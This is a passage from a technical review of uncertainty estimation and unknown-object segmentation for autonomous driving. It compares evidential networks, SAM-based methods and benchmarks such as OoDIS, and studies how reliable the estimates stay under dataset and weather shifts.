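Gasperini and colleagues also tried other uncertainty measures in the same system and compared their panoptic quality on the unknown objects in Lost and Found. Panoptic quality multiplies the average IoU of the matched objects by an F1 score for finding them. Softmax uncertainty scored 0.10 out of 100, a standard Dirichlet network 2.09, a method based on Gaussian processes 4.65, and their own Dirichlet version 7.94. Evidential outputs can be much better than softmax, but the details of training made almost a fourfold difference between the two Dirichlet networks, and even the best score was low.

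The system missed some obstacles because the threshold left too few pixels to cluster. In other cases, high uncertainty spread to familiar areas because the whole scene was unusual. The system could also treat a fence as an "object" because it does not separate unknown things from unknown background.

### Prior2Former

When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the softmax in Mask2Former with a Dirichlet distribution, panoptic quality on Cityscapes fell from 60.3 to 50.3. Their network, *Prior2Former*, instead applies evidential learning to predicting whether a pixel belongs to a particular mask, and its panoptic quality was 59.4.

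Each query in *Prior2Former* produces two mask vectors instead of one, one for $\alpha$ and one for $\beta$. The network multiplies each by every pixel's vector, makes the results positive and adds 1, then uses $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ as the probability that the pixel belongs to the mask. The class scores still come from an ordinary softmax.

*Prior2Former* also uses evidence to choose which pixels to train on. Like Mask2Former, it calculates its mask loss on a sample of pixels. It takes 75% of that sample from the pixels with the lowest $\alpha+\beta$, where the network has found little evidence either way, and the rest at random.

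The loss on those pixels is the negative logarithm of the Beta density at the label, which is 1 inside the object and 0 outside. When both Beta parameters are above 1, the density is zero at exactly 0 and 1, so the loss would be infinite. The code presumably uses labels slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 instead.

A second loss, the dice loss, compares whole masks. It is one minus the ratio of twice their overlap to the sum of their areas. Most pixels lie outside any given object, so training could mostly increase $\beta$. The symmetric version therefore calculates the dice loss once for the object, using $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and once for everything else, using $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, and averages the two.

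To score a pixel in a new image, the program discards every mask classified as "no object". Among the rest, it selects the mask $i^*$ with the largest $\alpha$ at that pixel and calculates

$$U = -\,p_C \cdot \frac{\alpha_{i^*}}{\alpha_{i^*}+\beta_{i^*}}$$

where $p_C$ is the highest softmax score of that mask. A value closer to zero means more uncertainty.

Suppose that, at a pixel on a pallet, a road mask has $\alpha = 40$ and $\beta = 60$, a car mask has $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 1$, and both have a class score of 0.9. If the program chooses the mask with the highest probability, it selects the car and $U = -0.81$. If it chooses the mask with the most evidence, it selects the road and $U = -0.36$. With the threshold of −0.6 that Schmidt and colleagues used for Lost and Found, the program flags the pixel only in the second case.

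However, the total evidence does not enter the score directly. The method uses evidence only to select the mask, and the final score is a product of two ordinary probabilities. If the selected mask has a class score of 0.95, Beta(18, 2) and Beta(180, 20) both give $U = -0.855$, despite the tenfold difference between their parameters. An unfamiliar object with a confident mask and a confident wrong class will therefore go unflagged, even if the total evidence is low.

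*Prior2Former* also ends with DBSCAN, which it applies to the pixel vectors that the network already uses to build its masks. Unlike U3HS, it needs no extra loss to train these embeddings. Its threshold was −0.6 for the Lost and Found test set and −0.4 for two others with more unusual scenes, where uncertainty was higher overall. A car on the road would need some way to adjust the threshold on its own.

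### What the evidence contributes

Schmidt and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table shows per-pixel AP and FPR95 on Road Anomaly, which contains unusual things on roads, and on a Lost and Found test set.

| Version | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 58.6 | 46.3 | 66.6 | 16.8 |
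| No filter for "no object" masks | 40.5 | 46.4 | 66.4 | 16.8 |
| No symmetric dice loss | 53.1 | 72.7 | 45.3 | 95.9 |
| No evidence-guided sampling | 47.2 | 58.9 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| Mask2Former's usual uncertainty score | 48.6 | 62.2 | 61.2 | 88.4 |

On Lost and Found, removing evidence-guided sampling reduced AP the most, from 66.6 to 23.1. Changing only the trained network's final score, as in the last row, raised FPR95 from 16.8 to 88.4. Evidence therefore seems to help both in training and in selecting the mask. The parts also interact, since removing both the filter and the symmetric loss gave an FPR95 of 28.4, far better than removing only the symmetric loss.

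No row in the ablation uses $\alpha+\beta$ as the final score, so the ablation does not test whether the amount of evidence is a good sign of unfamiliarity. *Prior2Former* beat U3HS on the OoDIS benchmark for separating unknown objects, though both scored low.

### Does low evidence mean the network has not learned enough?

The strongest criticism of evidential learning is that its uncertainty need not shrink as training data grows, as epistemic uncertainty should.

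The U3HS loss rewards the network for predicting ever more evidence for the same mean, however few training images there are. Suppose that 90% of the pixels with a certain appearance belong to a truck. The average loss is 0.352 if the network predicts Beta(18, 2) and 0.328 if it predicts Beta(180, 20). Both distributions have a mean of 0.9, and the loss keeps falling towards 0.325 as the two parameters grow in the same ratio.

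*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a broad group of losses without a penalty, a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the loss by concentrating its predicted distribution on a single probability. In the paper's experiment on artificial data, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the training set.

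They also propose a reference for epistemic uncertainty, which is the spread of an ordinary network's predictions when it is trained on many fresh datasets of the same size. When they did this 100 times on a simple two-class problem, the evidential networks' spread clearly differed from the reference, especially where there was no training data. A penalty stops the evidence from growing without limit, but the penalty's weight then fixes an overall "uncertainty budget" for the training data.

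Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, calculated what several common penalised losses train a network to predict. If $\eta(x)$ is the true set of class probabilities for input $x$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal output with a flat prior is

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{\eta_k(x)}{\lambda}$$

For true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives Beta(10, 2) with $\lambda = 0.1$ and Beta(91, 11) with $\lambda = 0.01$. The number of training images does not appear in the formula. In experiments, more training data improved accuracy but left the supposed epistemic uncertainty almost unchanged. So a change from Beta(18, 2) to Beta(180, 20) may reflect a different $\lambda$ rather than ten times as much training data.

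These proofs don't all apply to the road-scene networks. U3HS uses the kind of unpenalised loss that Jürgens and colleagues analyse, but Hammam and colleagues and *Prior2Former* maximise a density instead. Those last two losses don't tie evidence to the amount of data either, so there is little reason to read their evidence totals as counts.

Another problem, according to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), is that the training signal can vanish when a network finds no evidence for an example, so the network cannot learn from the examples it most needs. The paper proposes an extra loss term to fix this.

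Defenders of evidential deep learning mostly accept the point about data but dispute its implications. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that evidential uncertainty is "distributional", meaning that it describes doubt about the class probabilities for one input, given a fixed set of weights. As they corrupted test images more heavily, evidential uncertainty rose along with other measures of distributional uncertainty, while the disagreement within an ensemble followed a different trend. Their account gives evidential uncertainty a coherent meaning, but also suggests that it cannot simply replace repeated predictions.

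A more modest defence of single-pass uncertainty estimates is that they are useful heuristics. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of search-engine clicks, takes this view and uses a penalty and early stopping to keep the predicted distributions from collapsing to a point. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) applies a stricter standard and proposes a test of whether stated epistemic uncertainty matches the real amount.

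Shen and colleagues interpret evidential networks as out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors that produce more total evidence for familiar inputs than for others. Jürgens and colleagues similarly note that OOD detection only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. This interpretation seems right for the road results, since finding a pallet only requires the network to assign its pixels higher uncertainty than the road around them.

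Shen and colleagues also tested a way to restore uncertainty about the weights. They trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network detected unfamiliar images better than the usual evidential methods, most clearly on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and its uncertainty did shrink with more data. Training takes more computation, but a car would still need only one pass per image. The gain may not carry over to street scenes, which are much harder than small pictures of single objects.

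With ordinary evidential methods, raw values of $u$ or $S$ cannot be compared directly across networks. A threshold chosen for one network may flag far too many or too few objects after retraining with a different penalty, even if both networks rank the same objects as most uncertain.

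## How well are unknown objects on the road found and separated?

If a network assigns its highest uncertainty to the pixels of unfamiliar objects, its output shows where those objects are but not how many there are. Suppose 30 sheep on a country road overlap in the image. A detector that marks the whole flock as one region, and nothing else, has a perfect per-pixel AP. When scored per object, that region has an IoU of about 0.03 with each sheep, so it counts as one false positive and 30 missed sheep.

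A vehicle needs to distinguish the sheep in a flock because one may run while the others stand still, and a program can only track a sheep from frame to frame if that sheep has its own mask. Some benchmarks count each connected patch of unknown pixels as one object, so they treat a flock as a single object when the animals touch in the image.

Per-pixel scores also depend mostly on large objects. In *UGainS*, Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues (2023) calculated the scores of a detector that finds only the 25 largest of the 188 unknown objects in a set of road images. Its per-pixel AP would be 69.03, but its per-object AP would be only 13.82, close to the share of objects it found (13.3%).

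### The test images

Lost cargo is rare, so researchers mostly stage it. For Lost and Found (2016), they placed objects on the road in front of a car and filmed them with a camera setup like the one used for Cityscapes. Huang and colleagues note that nine objects in its test images are previously unseen, which makes it suitable for testing how well unknown objects are detected. But its labels cover only the road and the objects, and include some bicycles and children as anomalies. Fishyscapes (2019) relabelled part of the set to fix this, and added a separate test with artificial anomalies pasted into street scenes.

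SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) has two parts. RoadAnomaly21 contains web photographs with animals and other unusual things anywhere in the picture. RoadObstacle21 shows mostly small objects staged on the road, some at night or in bad weather, and its evaluation covers only the drivable area.

Unlike these, *CODA* uses objects that appeared during ordinary driving. Its 1,500 images have boxes but no masks, so it can't test how accurately a method outlines objects. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes *CODA*'s objects as relatively common on real roads. Traffic cones, for example, are common but not among the 19 Cityscapes classes. Results on staged cargo and stray animals may therefore not apply to these everyday objects, or vice versa.

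### The design of OoDIS

*OoDIS* is a benchmark for separating unknown objects. Its 787 test images contain 1,735 objects and come from Fishyscapes Lost and Found (275 images), RoadAnomaly21 (100) and RoadObstacle21 (412). Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues labelled each object separately, which turned 262 connected patches in RoadAnomaly21 into 739 objects. They keep the test labels private and provide another 100 labelled images for tuning.

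Networks learn the 19 Cityscapes classes as the known ones. They may also train on auxiliary data, such as street scenes with COCO objects pasted in as artificial anomalies. The benchmark scores only the unknown objects and ignores ambiguous areas, such as bridges and the backs of street signs. Its main measure is the per-object AP that Cityscapes uses, extended to objects as small as 10 pixels. It also reports AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (AP50) and separate scores for objects below 1,000 pixels, from 1,000 to 10,000, and above 10,000.

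The overall score weights each dataset by its number of images. A method called Mask2Anomaly had an AP of 11.73 on Fishyscapes, 4.78 on RoadAnomaly21 and 17.23 on RoadObstacle21, so its mean is

$$\frac{275 \times 11.73 + 100 \times 4.78 + 412 \times 17.23}{787} = \frac{10{,}802.5}{787} = 13.73$$

The plain average of the three scores would be 11.25. RoadAnomaly21 makes up 13% of the weighted mean, although it contains 43% of the objects, including the flocks of sheep. The weighted mean therefore mostly measures how well a method finds a few obstacles on a road, and only slightly how well it separates objects in a crowd.

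### Turning uncertain pixels into prompts

UGainS starts from a version of Mask2Former and asks how well the known classes explain each pixel. If $m_n$ is the probability that a pixel belongs to mask $n$, and $p_{n,k}$ the probability that this mask shows known class $k$, the anomaly score is

$$U = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,k}\, m_n$$

A pixel on ordinary road might score −0.97 because a road mask covers it with high confidence. A pixel on a pallet might score only −0.32, with 0.27 coming from a road mask and 0.05 from a car mask. The closer the score is to zero, the more likely the pixel belongs to an unknown object. Training on street scenes with COCO objects pasted in strengthens this effect by teaching the network not to assign those regions to any known class.

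The program then selects 50 of the suspicious pixels by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen. A small box at the roadside can therefore get a point even if the scene contains a much larger object. The program passes each point as a prompt to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network trained to outline whatever lies at a given point without naming it. SAM proposes three masks of different sizes, which might cover a sheep's head, the whole sheep and the flock, and the program keeps the one that SAM rates highest. The object's confidence is the average anomaly score inside that mask.

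Several points often fall on the same object, so the last step is non-maximum suppression. On the Fishyscapes validation images, this step alone raised per-object AP from 6.12 to 29.75.

Nekrasov and colleagues also found that only 35% of the method's points landed on an unknown object, and 28% of the objects received no point. Choosing points at random put more of them on objects (57%) but missed 40% of the objects, because most of the points fell on large ones. Increasing the number of points from 50 to 300 lowered AP to 24.44, because the additional points produced more false masks.

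When the program was given one correct point for every object, AP rose to 49.94. Better uncertainty estimates could therefore improve the result a lot, but SAM's outlines would still limit it. In the same test, replacing SAM's confidence with the average anomaly score lowered AP to 36.18. This makes sense because the anomaly score measures how unfamiliar a region is, not how good its outline is.

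### Grouping pixels that touch

Mask2Anomaly also builds on Mask2Former and trains with COCO objects as artificial anomalies, but needs no second network. It groups touching pixels that have high anomaly scores. To remove false detections, it checks how each group overlaps with the masks of known classes and how evenly the class scores are divided. For example, a strip with high anomaly scores inside a mask that is clearly a car is probably part of the car.

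This works for boxes that are metres apart. But when the sheep touch, the grouping step joins them, and the filter can only accept or reject the whole group. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues found such merged objects in the method's output, and also found that it had missed some objects.

### The scores of 2024 and 2025

The table shows per-object AP for masks on *OoDIS*. U3HS and *Prior2Former* are the evidential networks that cluster uncertain pixels.

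| Method | Outlier examples | SAM | Fishyscapes | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | yes | yes | 27.14 | 11.42 | 27.22 | 25.19 |
| Mask2Anomaly | yes | no | 11.73 | 4.78 | 17.23 | 13.73 |
| Prior2Former | no | no | 5.60 | 0.59 | 2.25 | 3.21 |
| U3HS | no | no | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

All four methods did worst on RoadAnomaly21, where they had to separate the most objects. U3HS often detected an object but outlined it too roughly for the detection to count. Even with the lenient threshold of AP50, mean AP50 was only 42.81 for UGainS, 24.30 for Mask2Anomaly, 8.85 for Prior2Former and 0.58 for U3HS.

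None of these methods uses repeated predictions. According to Nekrasov and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, which do use them, are good at recognising when a whole image is unfamiliar but have been of limited use for segmenting anomalies.

### Small objects and false alarms

The scores for UGainS and Mask2Anomaly depend strongly on size:

| Object size | UGainS | Mask2Anomaly |
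|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 pixels | 8.50 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 pixels | 34.43 | 30.29 |
| Above 10,000 pixels | 17.41 | 32.19 |

Mask2Anomaly was almost twice as good as UGainS on large objects, so UGainS's lead comes from the small ones. UGainS may do worse on large objects because a single point on a large animal leads SAM to outline only part of it.

The group of smallest objects matters most for braking. In the image from a camera with a focal length of 2,200 pixels, a box 40 centimetres wide and high covers about 1,000 pixels at 27 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs roughly that distance to stop on a dry road, assuming a one-second reaction time. Farther away, the box belongs to this group, in which the best of these methods scored 8.50.

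UGainS also produced many false positives. In the benchmark's separate test for boxes, it made 12.36 predictions per image, while the images contain 2.2 unknown objects on average, so at least four out of five predictions must have been wrong. Mask2Anomaly made 9.74 per image and U3HS 3.80. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues set low thresholds to get many predictions, so a vehicle would not have to act on all of them. AP only partly reflects these false positives, because a false prediction does not lower it if it ranks below all the correct ones.

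### Results from 2026

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports much better mask scores on *OoDIS*: 32.6 on Fishyscapes, 17.7 on RoadAnomaly21 and 41.7 on RoadObstacle21. The mean, using the benchmark's weights, is about 35.5, ten points above UGainS.

*SAFe* does not use the uncertainty of a segmentation network's outputs. It takes image features from DINOv3, a large model that learned from unlabelled pictures, and estimates how common such features are in each Cityscapes class. The estimates come from normalizing flows, networks that reversibly transform a complicated distribution into a simple one, so that they can calculate exact likelihoods. For features $z$ at one place in the image, the program adds up the likelihoods over all known classes $y$, weighted by how common each class is:

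$$p(z) = \sum_{y} p(z \mid y)\,P(y)$$

A low value means the training images contained little like this. The method therefore measures almost directly what Schmidt and colleagues proposed as the definition of a corner case.

A newer version of SAM, SAM3, then outlines objects from a regular grid of points, and the program averages the anomaly score within each outline. SAM3 also accepts text, so the program prompts it with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky" and stops treating those areas as possible anomalies. On the Fishyscapes validation images, these two steps together raised per-pixel AP from 60.4 to 81.3, but FPR95 also rose, from 2.5% to 11.0%. The second step might also cause the program to miss a fallen tree blocking the road, because SAM3 could label it as vegetation.

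*SAFe* takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in that time, so the current method suits sorting recorded images rather than driving.

Box detection has improved even more. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add unusual objects, such as penguins, to street scenes and trained ordinary detectors to find them as one additional class. A second model checked the edited images because the generator sometimes replaced a car with another car. The best detector overall scored 55.6 on RoadObstacle21, 29.4 on RoadAnomaly21 and 39.2 on Fishyscapes, for a weighted mean of 46.5. UGainS scored 11.14 on the same task.

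Mask-based methods can score much worse on boxes than on masks, so the two scores are not interchangeable. For example, if a mask covers a square object of 20 by 20 pixels perfectly but has a stray line one pixel wide and 10 pixels long sticking out from one side, its IoU is still 0.98, while the IoU of the box around it drops to 0.67. A detector trained to predict boxes avoids this problem, but it does not separate the outlines of overlapping objects, such as sheep.

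False alarms remain common. One of the new detectors found 474 of the 557 objects in RoadObstacle21 and reported 471 that were not there. On RoadAnomaly21, it found 419 objects, missed 312 and made 1,222 false detections. Ilyas and colleagues note that their training images contained at most three painted objects each, which prepares a detector poorly for scenes with many objects, such as a flock of animals.

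Per-pixel scores are much higher than per-object scores. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports a per-pixel AP of 93.12 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where *SAFe* has a per-object AP of 32.6. Finding unknown regions is mostly solved on these images, but methods still struggle to find and outline each unknown object.

### Language-image models

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, scores how well a phrase describes an image. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use it to check suspicious patches without training anything. They found that one of Mask2Former's 100 queries reliably covers the road. Their method fills in the outline of that query's mask and treats any holes in the mask as possible obstacles. It then uses CLIP to compare each hole with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If CLIP's confidence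 in one of them is above 80%, the patch no longer counts as unknown.

On the Fishyscapes validation images, their method reached a per-pixel AP of 67.41, compared with 17.20 for the method they built on. Adding phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised it to 75.01. UGainS had already reached 80.08 in 2023, so this is the best result only among the methods they compared, although they call it the best on the dataset. The query that covers the road also depends on the trained network, so it might change after retraining and someone would have to find it again.

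### Does auxiliary data give the answer away?

Most high-scoring methods train on artificial anomalies or rely on large models trained elsewhere. Schmidt and colleagues, who built *Prior2Former* without either, argue that both leak information about the unknown objects into the network. For example, COCO has classes for sheep and cows, so a flock of sheep in RoadAnomaly21 is not really unknown to a network trained with COCO animals pasted onto streets. Schmidt and colleagues expect such methods to do worse on objects that differ from their training anomalies. Foundation models such as SAM and CLIP cover far more objects, but in their view never all of them. Since RoadAnomaly21 and CLIP's training images both came from the web, CLIP may even have been trained on some of the test images.

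UGainS, which uses auxiliary data, scored almost eight times as high as *Prior2Former* on *OoDIS*, and part of this advantage seems to come from the outlier examples themselves. When Schmidt and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly without outliers and gave it *Prior2Former*'s clustering step, its panoptic quality on unknown objects in Lost and Found was 9.91, slightly below *Prior2Former*'s 11.22. With outliers, Mask2Anomaly had four times *Prior2Former*'s AP on *OoDIS*. The two tests use different measures, but Mask2Anomaly's lower score without outliers suggests that its lead on *OoDIS* does not come from a better estimate of uncertainty.

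Ilyas and colleagues tested whether detection depends on training with outlier examples that resemble the test objects. Of the 90 kinds of object they had painted into their training images, 20 also occurred in the test sets. Removing those 20 lowered one detector's AP on Lost and Found from 32.0 to 30.5, while removing 20 unrelated kinds lowered it to 31.5. Another detector's AP fell from 29.2 to 25.6 and 25.1 respectively. The variety of the painted objects therefore seems to matter more than whether they match the test objects. This weakens the objection that the network simply memorises the test objects, but does not rule it out, because both detectors had already trained on large collections of everyday objects. That earlier training was not enough by itself, since a detector then trained only on known street objects found 142 of the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle21.

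Access to a foundation model does not guarantee a good result. In *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025), a large model used without further training reached a per-pixel AP of 50.02 on RoadAnomaly, an earlier and smaller version of RoadAnomaly21. The best trained method reached 95.21 on the same dataset. However, *SAFe* beat UGainS without any outlier examples, so good use of foundation models can apparently replace such examples.

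A company that wants its cars to notice a mattress on the motorway can use every model and dataset available, so for it the scores seem the better argument. But the scores of UGainS or *SAFe* are little evidence of whether a network's own uncertainty reveals what it has not learned. The restriction that Schmidt and colleagues propose is the right one for that question, and under it the mean AP on *OoDIS* is 3.21. The gap is smaller on PANIC, another unknown-object benchmark, where Delić and colleagues list a panoptic quality of 52.9 for *Prior2Former* and 62.0 for *SAFe*.

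### Unknown objects in lidar data

Lidar might help, since a pallet sticks up from the road whatever it looks like. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,661 lidar scans with matching camera images in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. They placed some unknown objects, such as ladders and shopping carts, on or beside the road and met others by chance. The benchmark scores individual lidar points, so it does not test whether a method can separate objects.

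The most balanced method, LIDO, had an AUROC of 91.70% and an FPR95 of 32.66%. Another method had the highest per-point AP, 12.57, but an FPR95 of 100%. It scored some unknown points as very likely to be unknown but others as less likely than nearly all other points, so it could detect 95% of them only by flagging the entire scene. Adding camera images improved the recognition of known classes in ordinary scenes but did not consistently improve results for unknown objects. In one network, it lowered AUROC by up to 23.5 points.

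The test scans contain about 308 unknown points each. If a scan also has 100,000 ordinary points, LIDO's FPR95 means it would wrongly flag about 32,700 of them while correctly flagging 293 unknown points. Yan and colleagues set a threshold on separate validation scans to catch 95% of unknown points and applied it to the test scans. The points LIDO flagged had an IoU of 1.07% with the real unknown objects.

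## Do the estimates hold up when the dataset, the network or the weather changes?

Developers who choose an uncertainty method from a published test usually apply it to another network, on other roads and in worse weather. In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie examined how reliable uncertainty estimates from repeated predictions remain under such changes. Schmidt and colleagues did the same for evidential networks, in the paper that defines corner cases by the training data.

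### The U-SEG experiments

Smith and Ferrie used Mask2Former throughout so that they could change one thing at a time. They used two datasets, Cityscapes and VIPER (simulated street scenes), and three backbones: ResNet50 (an older convolutional network), Swin-B (a transformer) and DINOv2 (a foundation model). They also trained networks on one dataset and tested them on images from the other.

The repeated predictions came from three methods. Monte Carlo dropout, applied only in the pixel decoder at a rate of 0.1, used 3, 5 or 10 passes. Test-time augmentation mirrored the image or rescaled it to 0.8 and 1.25 times its size. The third method took the predictions for up to five earlier video frames and shifted their pixels to line up with the current frame. Combining methods multiplies the number of predictions, so three dropout passes on an image and its mirror image give six. Including a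 single run of the network, there were 39 configurations, with up to 20 predictions each.

Smith and Ferrie judged the uncertainty estimates on three tasks:

- Failure detection: rank images by uncertainty so that a user can discard those the network segmented worst. The measure is the error of the images that remain, averaged over all possible cut-offs.
- OOD detection: distinguish images that contain an added unfamiliar object from the same images without it, measured by AUROC.
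- Calibration: match each pixel's confidence to the share of pixels with that confidence that are right.

The first two tasks need one number per image, which the program gets by combining the pixels' uncertainties, for example by adding them up.

The baseline is the same network with the same weights, run once without dropout. A single pass also provides uncertainty scores, such as the entropy of the class scores, with a fraction of the computation. Smith and Ferrie point out that papers on new methods often omit this simple baseline and compare only with other complicated methods.

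The results for failure and OOD detection are the best across all the uncertainty measures each configuration allows. A single pass allows six measures and repeated predictions allow up to eleven, so repeated predictions had more chances to do well. A developer has to choose the measure before seeing the results, so the gains from repeated predictions would probably be smaller in practice.

### No configuration wins everywhere

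Compared with a single pass, repeated predictions ranged from about 75% better to more than 100% worse. The worst results were for panoptic calibration, where 100% worse presumably means the error doubled. No pairing of dataset and backbone gave a repeatable improvement.

Panoptic results were usually worse than semantic ones, both in absolute terms and relative to the single pass. Smith and Ferrie think this is mainly because panoptic segmentation must assign each pixel to the right object as well as the right class. The predicted object must also overlap enough with the real one, so small errors along borders matter more.

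For panoptic failure detection, a single pass often matched or beat repeated predictions. One reason is that the measure depends on the quality of the segmentation as well as on the ranking of the images. Suppose the images that a user keeps have an average error of 0.30 with a single pass. Dropout might reduce this by 0.02 by ranking the images better, but add 0.03 by making the masks worse. The error would then be 0.31, slightly higher than with a single pass, even though the uncertainty estimates had improved.

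Repeated predictions improved OOD detection more consistently, often by a double-digit percentage. The best measure was clearly mutual information, which captures the disagreement between predictions and so requires more than one pass. This fits the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the useful kind for detecting unfamiliar objects.

Combining dropout with test-time augmentation improved the calibration of semantic segmentation. On most other tasks, a combination performed roughly like the average of the methods it combined, even though computing time grows about in proportion to the number of predictions. Test-time augmentation alone was simple and effective, as *ValUES* had found.

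When Smith and Ferrie tested a network on the dataset it had not been trained on, absolute performance fell sharply, but the gains over the single-pass baseline varied no more than they did between datasets and backbones. A method can therefore still outperform the baseline when both perform too poorly to use.

DINOv2 had no clear advantage, even though foundation models had dominated the BRAVO challenge, a competition in reliable street-scene segmentation. This result is weak evidence about foundation models in general, because Smith and Ferrie had trouble training DINOv2. On Cityscapes, it reached a panoptic quality of 55.7, compared with 62.1 for the much older ResNet50.

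### Why earlier frames look so good

Predictions from earlier video frames did exceptionally well at OOD detection, but mostly because of how the test images were made. Mohan, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2023) made them in *Panoptic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* by cutting objects such as cats and desks out of other photographs and pasting them into Cityscapes images. The earlier frames of the same videos do not contain these objects, so the predictions for those frames disagree with the prediction for the current one.

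A real desk that has fallen off a lorry would usually be visible in the earlier frames too. The network could make the same mistake in all of them, and the disagreement would disappear. Smith and Ferrie acknowledge that the result is partly an artefact of their test.

Adding more earlier frames made OOD detection worse, which supports this explanation. If each prediction is fully certain and only the current frame contains the desk, the mutual information is 1 bit with one earlier frame but only 0.65 bits with five, because the current frame is then one of six.

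The method could still help detect things that appear suddenly, such as a child running out from behind a van, but it would then be detecting change rather than unfamiliarity. For failure detection, using more frames also made results worse, especially for panoptic segmentation. The program never lines up the frames perfectly, and its errors accumulate along the borders of objects.

### What carries over to instance segmentation

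*U-SEG* tested semantic and panoptic segmentation but not instance segmentation. Mask2Former uses the same queries and masks for all three tasks, so matching objects across predictions is the same problem in each. The panoptic results are more relevant here because panoptic segmentation also has to separate objects. Uncertainty in instance segmentation probably depends just as much on the dataset and backbone, so a developer would have to test it again after changing either.

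The sizes of the gains and losses probably don't carry over. *U-SEG* scores whole images, including road and sky, so it does not show whether high uncertainty about one truck means the truck's mask is wrong. Riedlinger and colleagues found that dropout helped to judge individual boxes, so the poor results for panoptic failure detection may not apply to single objects.

### When the whole picture changes

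Schmidt and colleagues tested covariate corner cases, in which the image as a whole is new but its contents are familiar. They trained U3HS and Prior2Former on Cityscapes and looked for a single score per image that would separate Cityscapes images from shifted ones. The shifted images came from the Indian Driving Dataset, the A2D2 driving dataset and ACDC, which contains real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Two more sets consisted of Cityscapes images with artificial fog or rain.

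One score was the average uncertainty over all pixels. The other was density in feature space, which measures how common an image's features are among the training images. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Shifted images | U3HS, mean uncertainty | Prior2Former, mean uncertainty | Density, Gaussian mixture | Density, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Driving Dataset | 9.5 | 70.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
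| A2D2 | 37.0 | 18.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| ACDC | 29.5 | 44.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Artificial rain | 44.6 | 49.7 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Artificial fog | 50.2 | 66.0 | 84.5 | 85.1 |

An AUROC of 9.5% is worse than guessing. If someone picks one Indian and one Cityscapes image at random, U3HS is more uncertain about the Indian image only 9.5% of the time, even though it trained on streets like those in Cityscapes.

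Reversing the score would turn 9.5% into 90.5%, so the average contains information about the shift. But a developer would have to know in advance whether a high or a low average indicates a shift, and this varies between datasets. Reversing Prior2Former's score would raise its AUROC on A2D2 from 18.5% to 81.5% but lower it on the Indian Driving Dataset from 70.2% to 29.8%.

### Why the average fails

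Averaging the uncertainty over all pixels discards its location. Networks are usually uncertain along the edges of objects, so the average depends partly on how many edges the picture contains. Suppose 10% of the pixels in a busy Cityscapes street lie along edges and have an uncertainty of 0.5, while the rest have 0.02. The average is then 0.068. In a shifted image of an open road, 4% of pixels might lie along edges, again at 0.5, while the rest have 0.04. The average falls to 0.058, although the network is twice as uncertain about the pixels away from edges.

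Schmidt and colleagues give similar reasons. They also suggest that the two networks' uncertainty is poorly calibrated because neither network was trained on unfamiliar examples, and that this uncertainty responds more to small unknown objects than to changes in the whole scene.

Averaging works better on some datasets than on others. In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) compared ways of turning an uncertainty map into one number, mainly with Monte Carlo dropout. The plain average performed close to guessing in six of ten tests of OOD detection, most of which used medical or other non-driving images. But it was competitive when a network trained on video game scenes processed real Cityscapes images.

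In that street-scene test, another measure clearly separated the two datasets. It calculates how much of the uncertainty lies along sharp edges in the uncertainty map, which was blurrier for the unfamiliar images. The map can therefore contain information that its average loses. Guarino and colleagues found that no measure was best everywhere, but averaging within each predicted class first, or combining several measures, usually worked better than the plain average.

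Adding up uncertainty over the pixels also worked reasonably well in *U-SEG*, where the familiar and unfamiliar images had the same backgrounds and so had nearly the same number of edges outside the pasted object. Images from another country don't have matching backgrounds.

### Density in feature space

Density does not use the network's predictions at all. Schmidt and colleagues passed each image through the encoder of U3HS, which produces a grid of features, and averaged each feature over the grid. This gives one vector $z$ per image. They stored the vectors of all the training images and scored a new image by its distance to the 50th-nearest one:

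$$s(z) = -\lVert z - z_{(50)} \rVert^2$$

A very negative score means that few training images are similar to the input. The alternative is to fit a Gaussian mixture to the training vectors and use its density at $z$. Both scores approximate the probability in the paper's definition of a covariate corner case.

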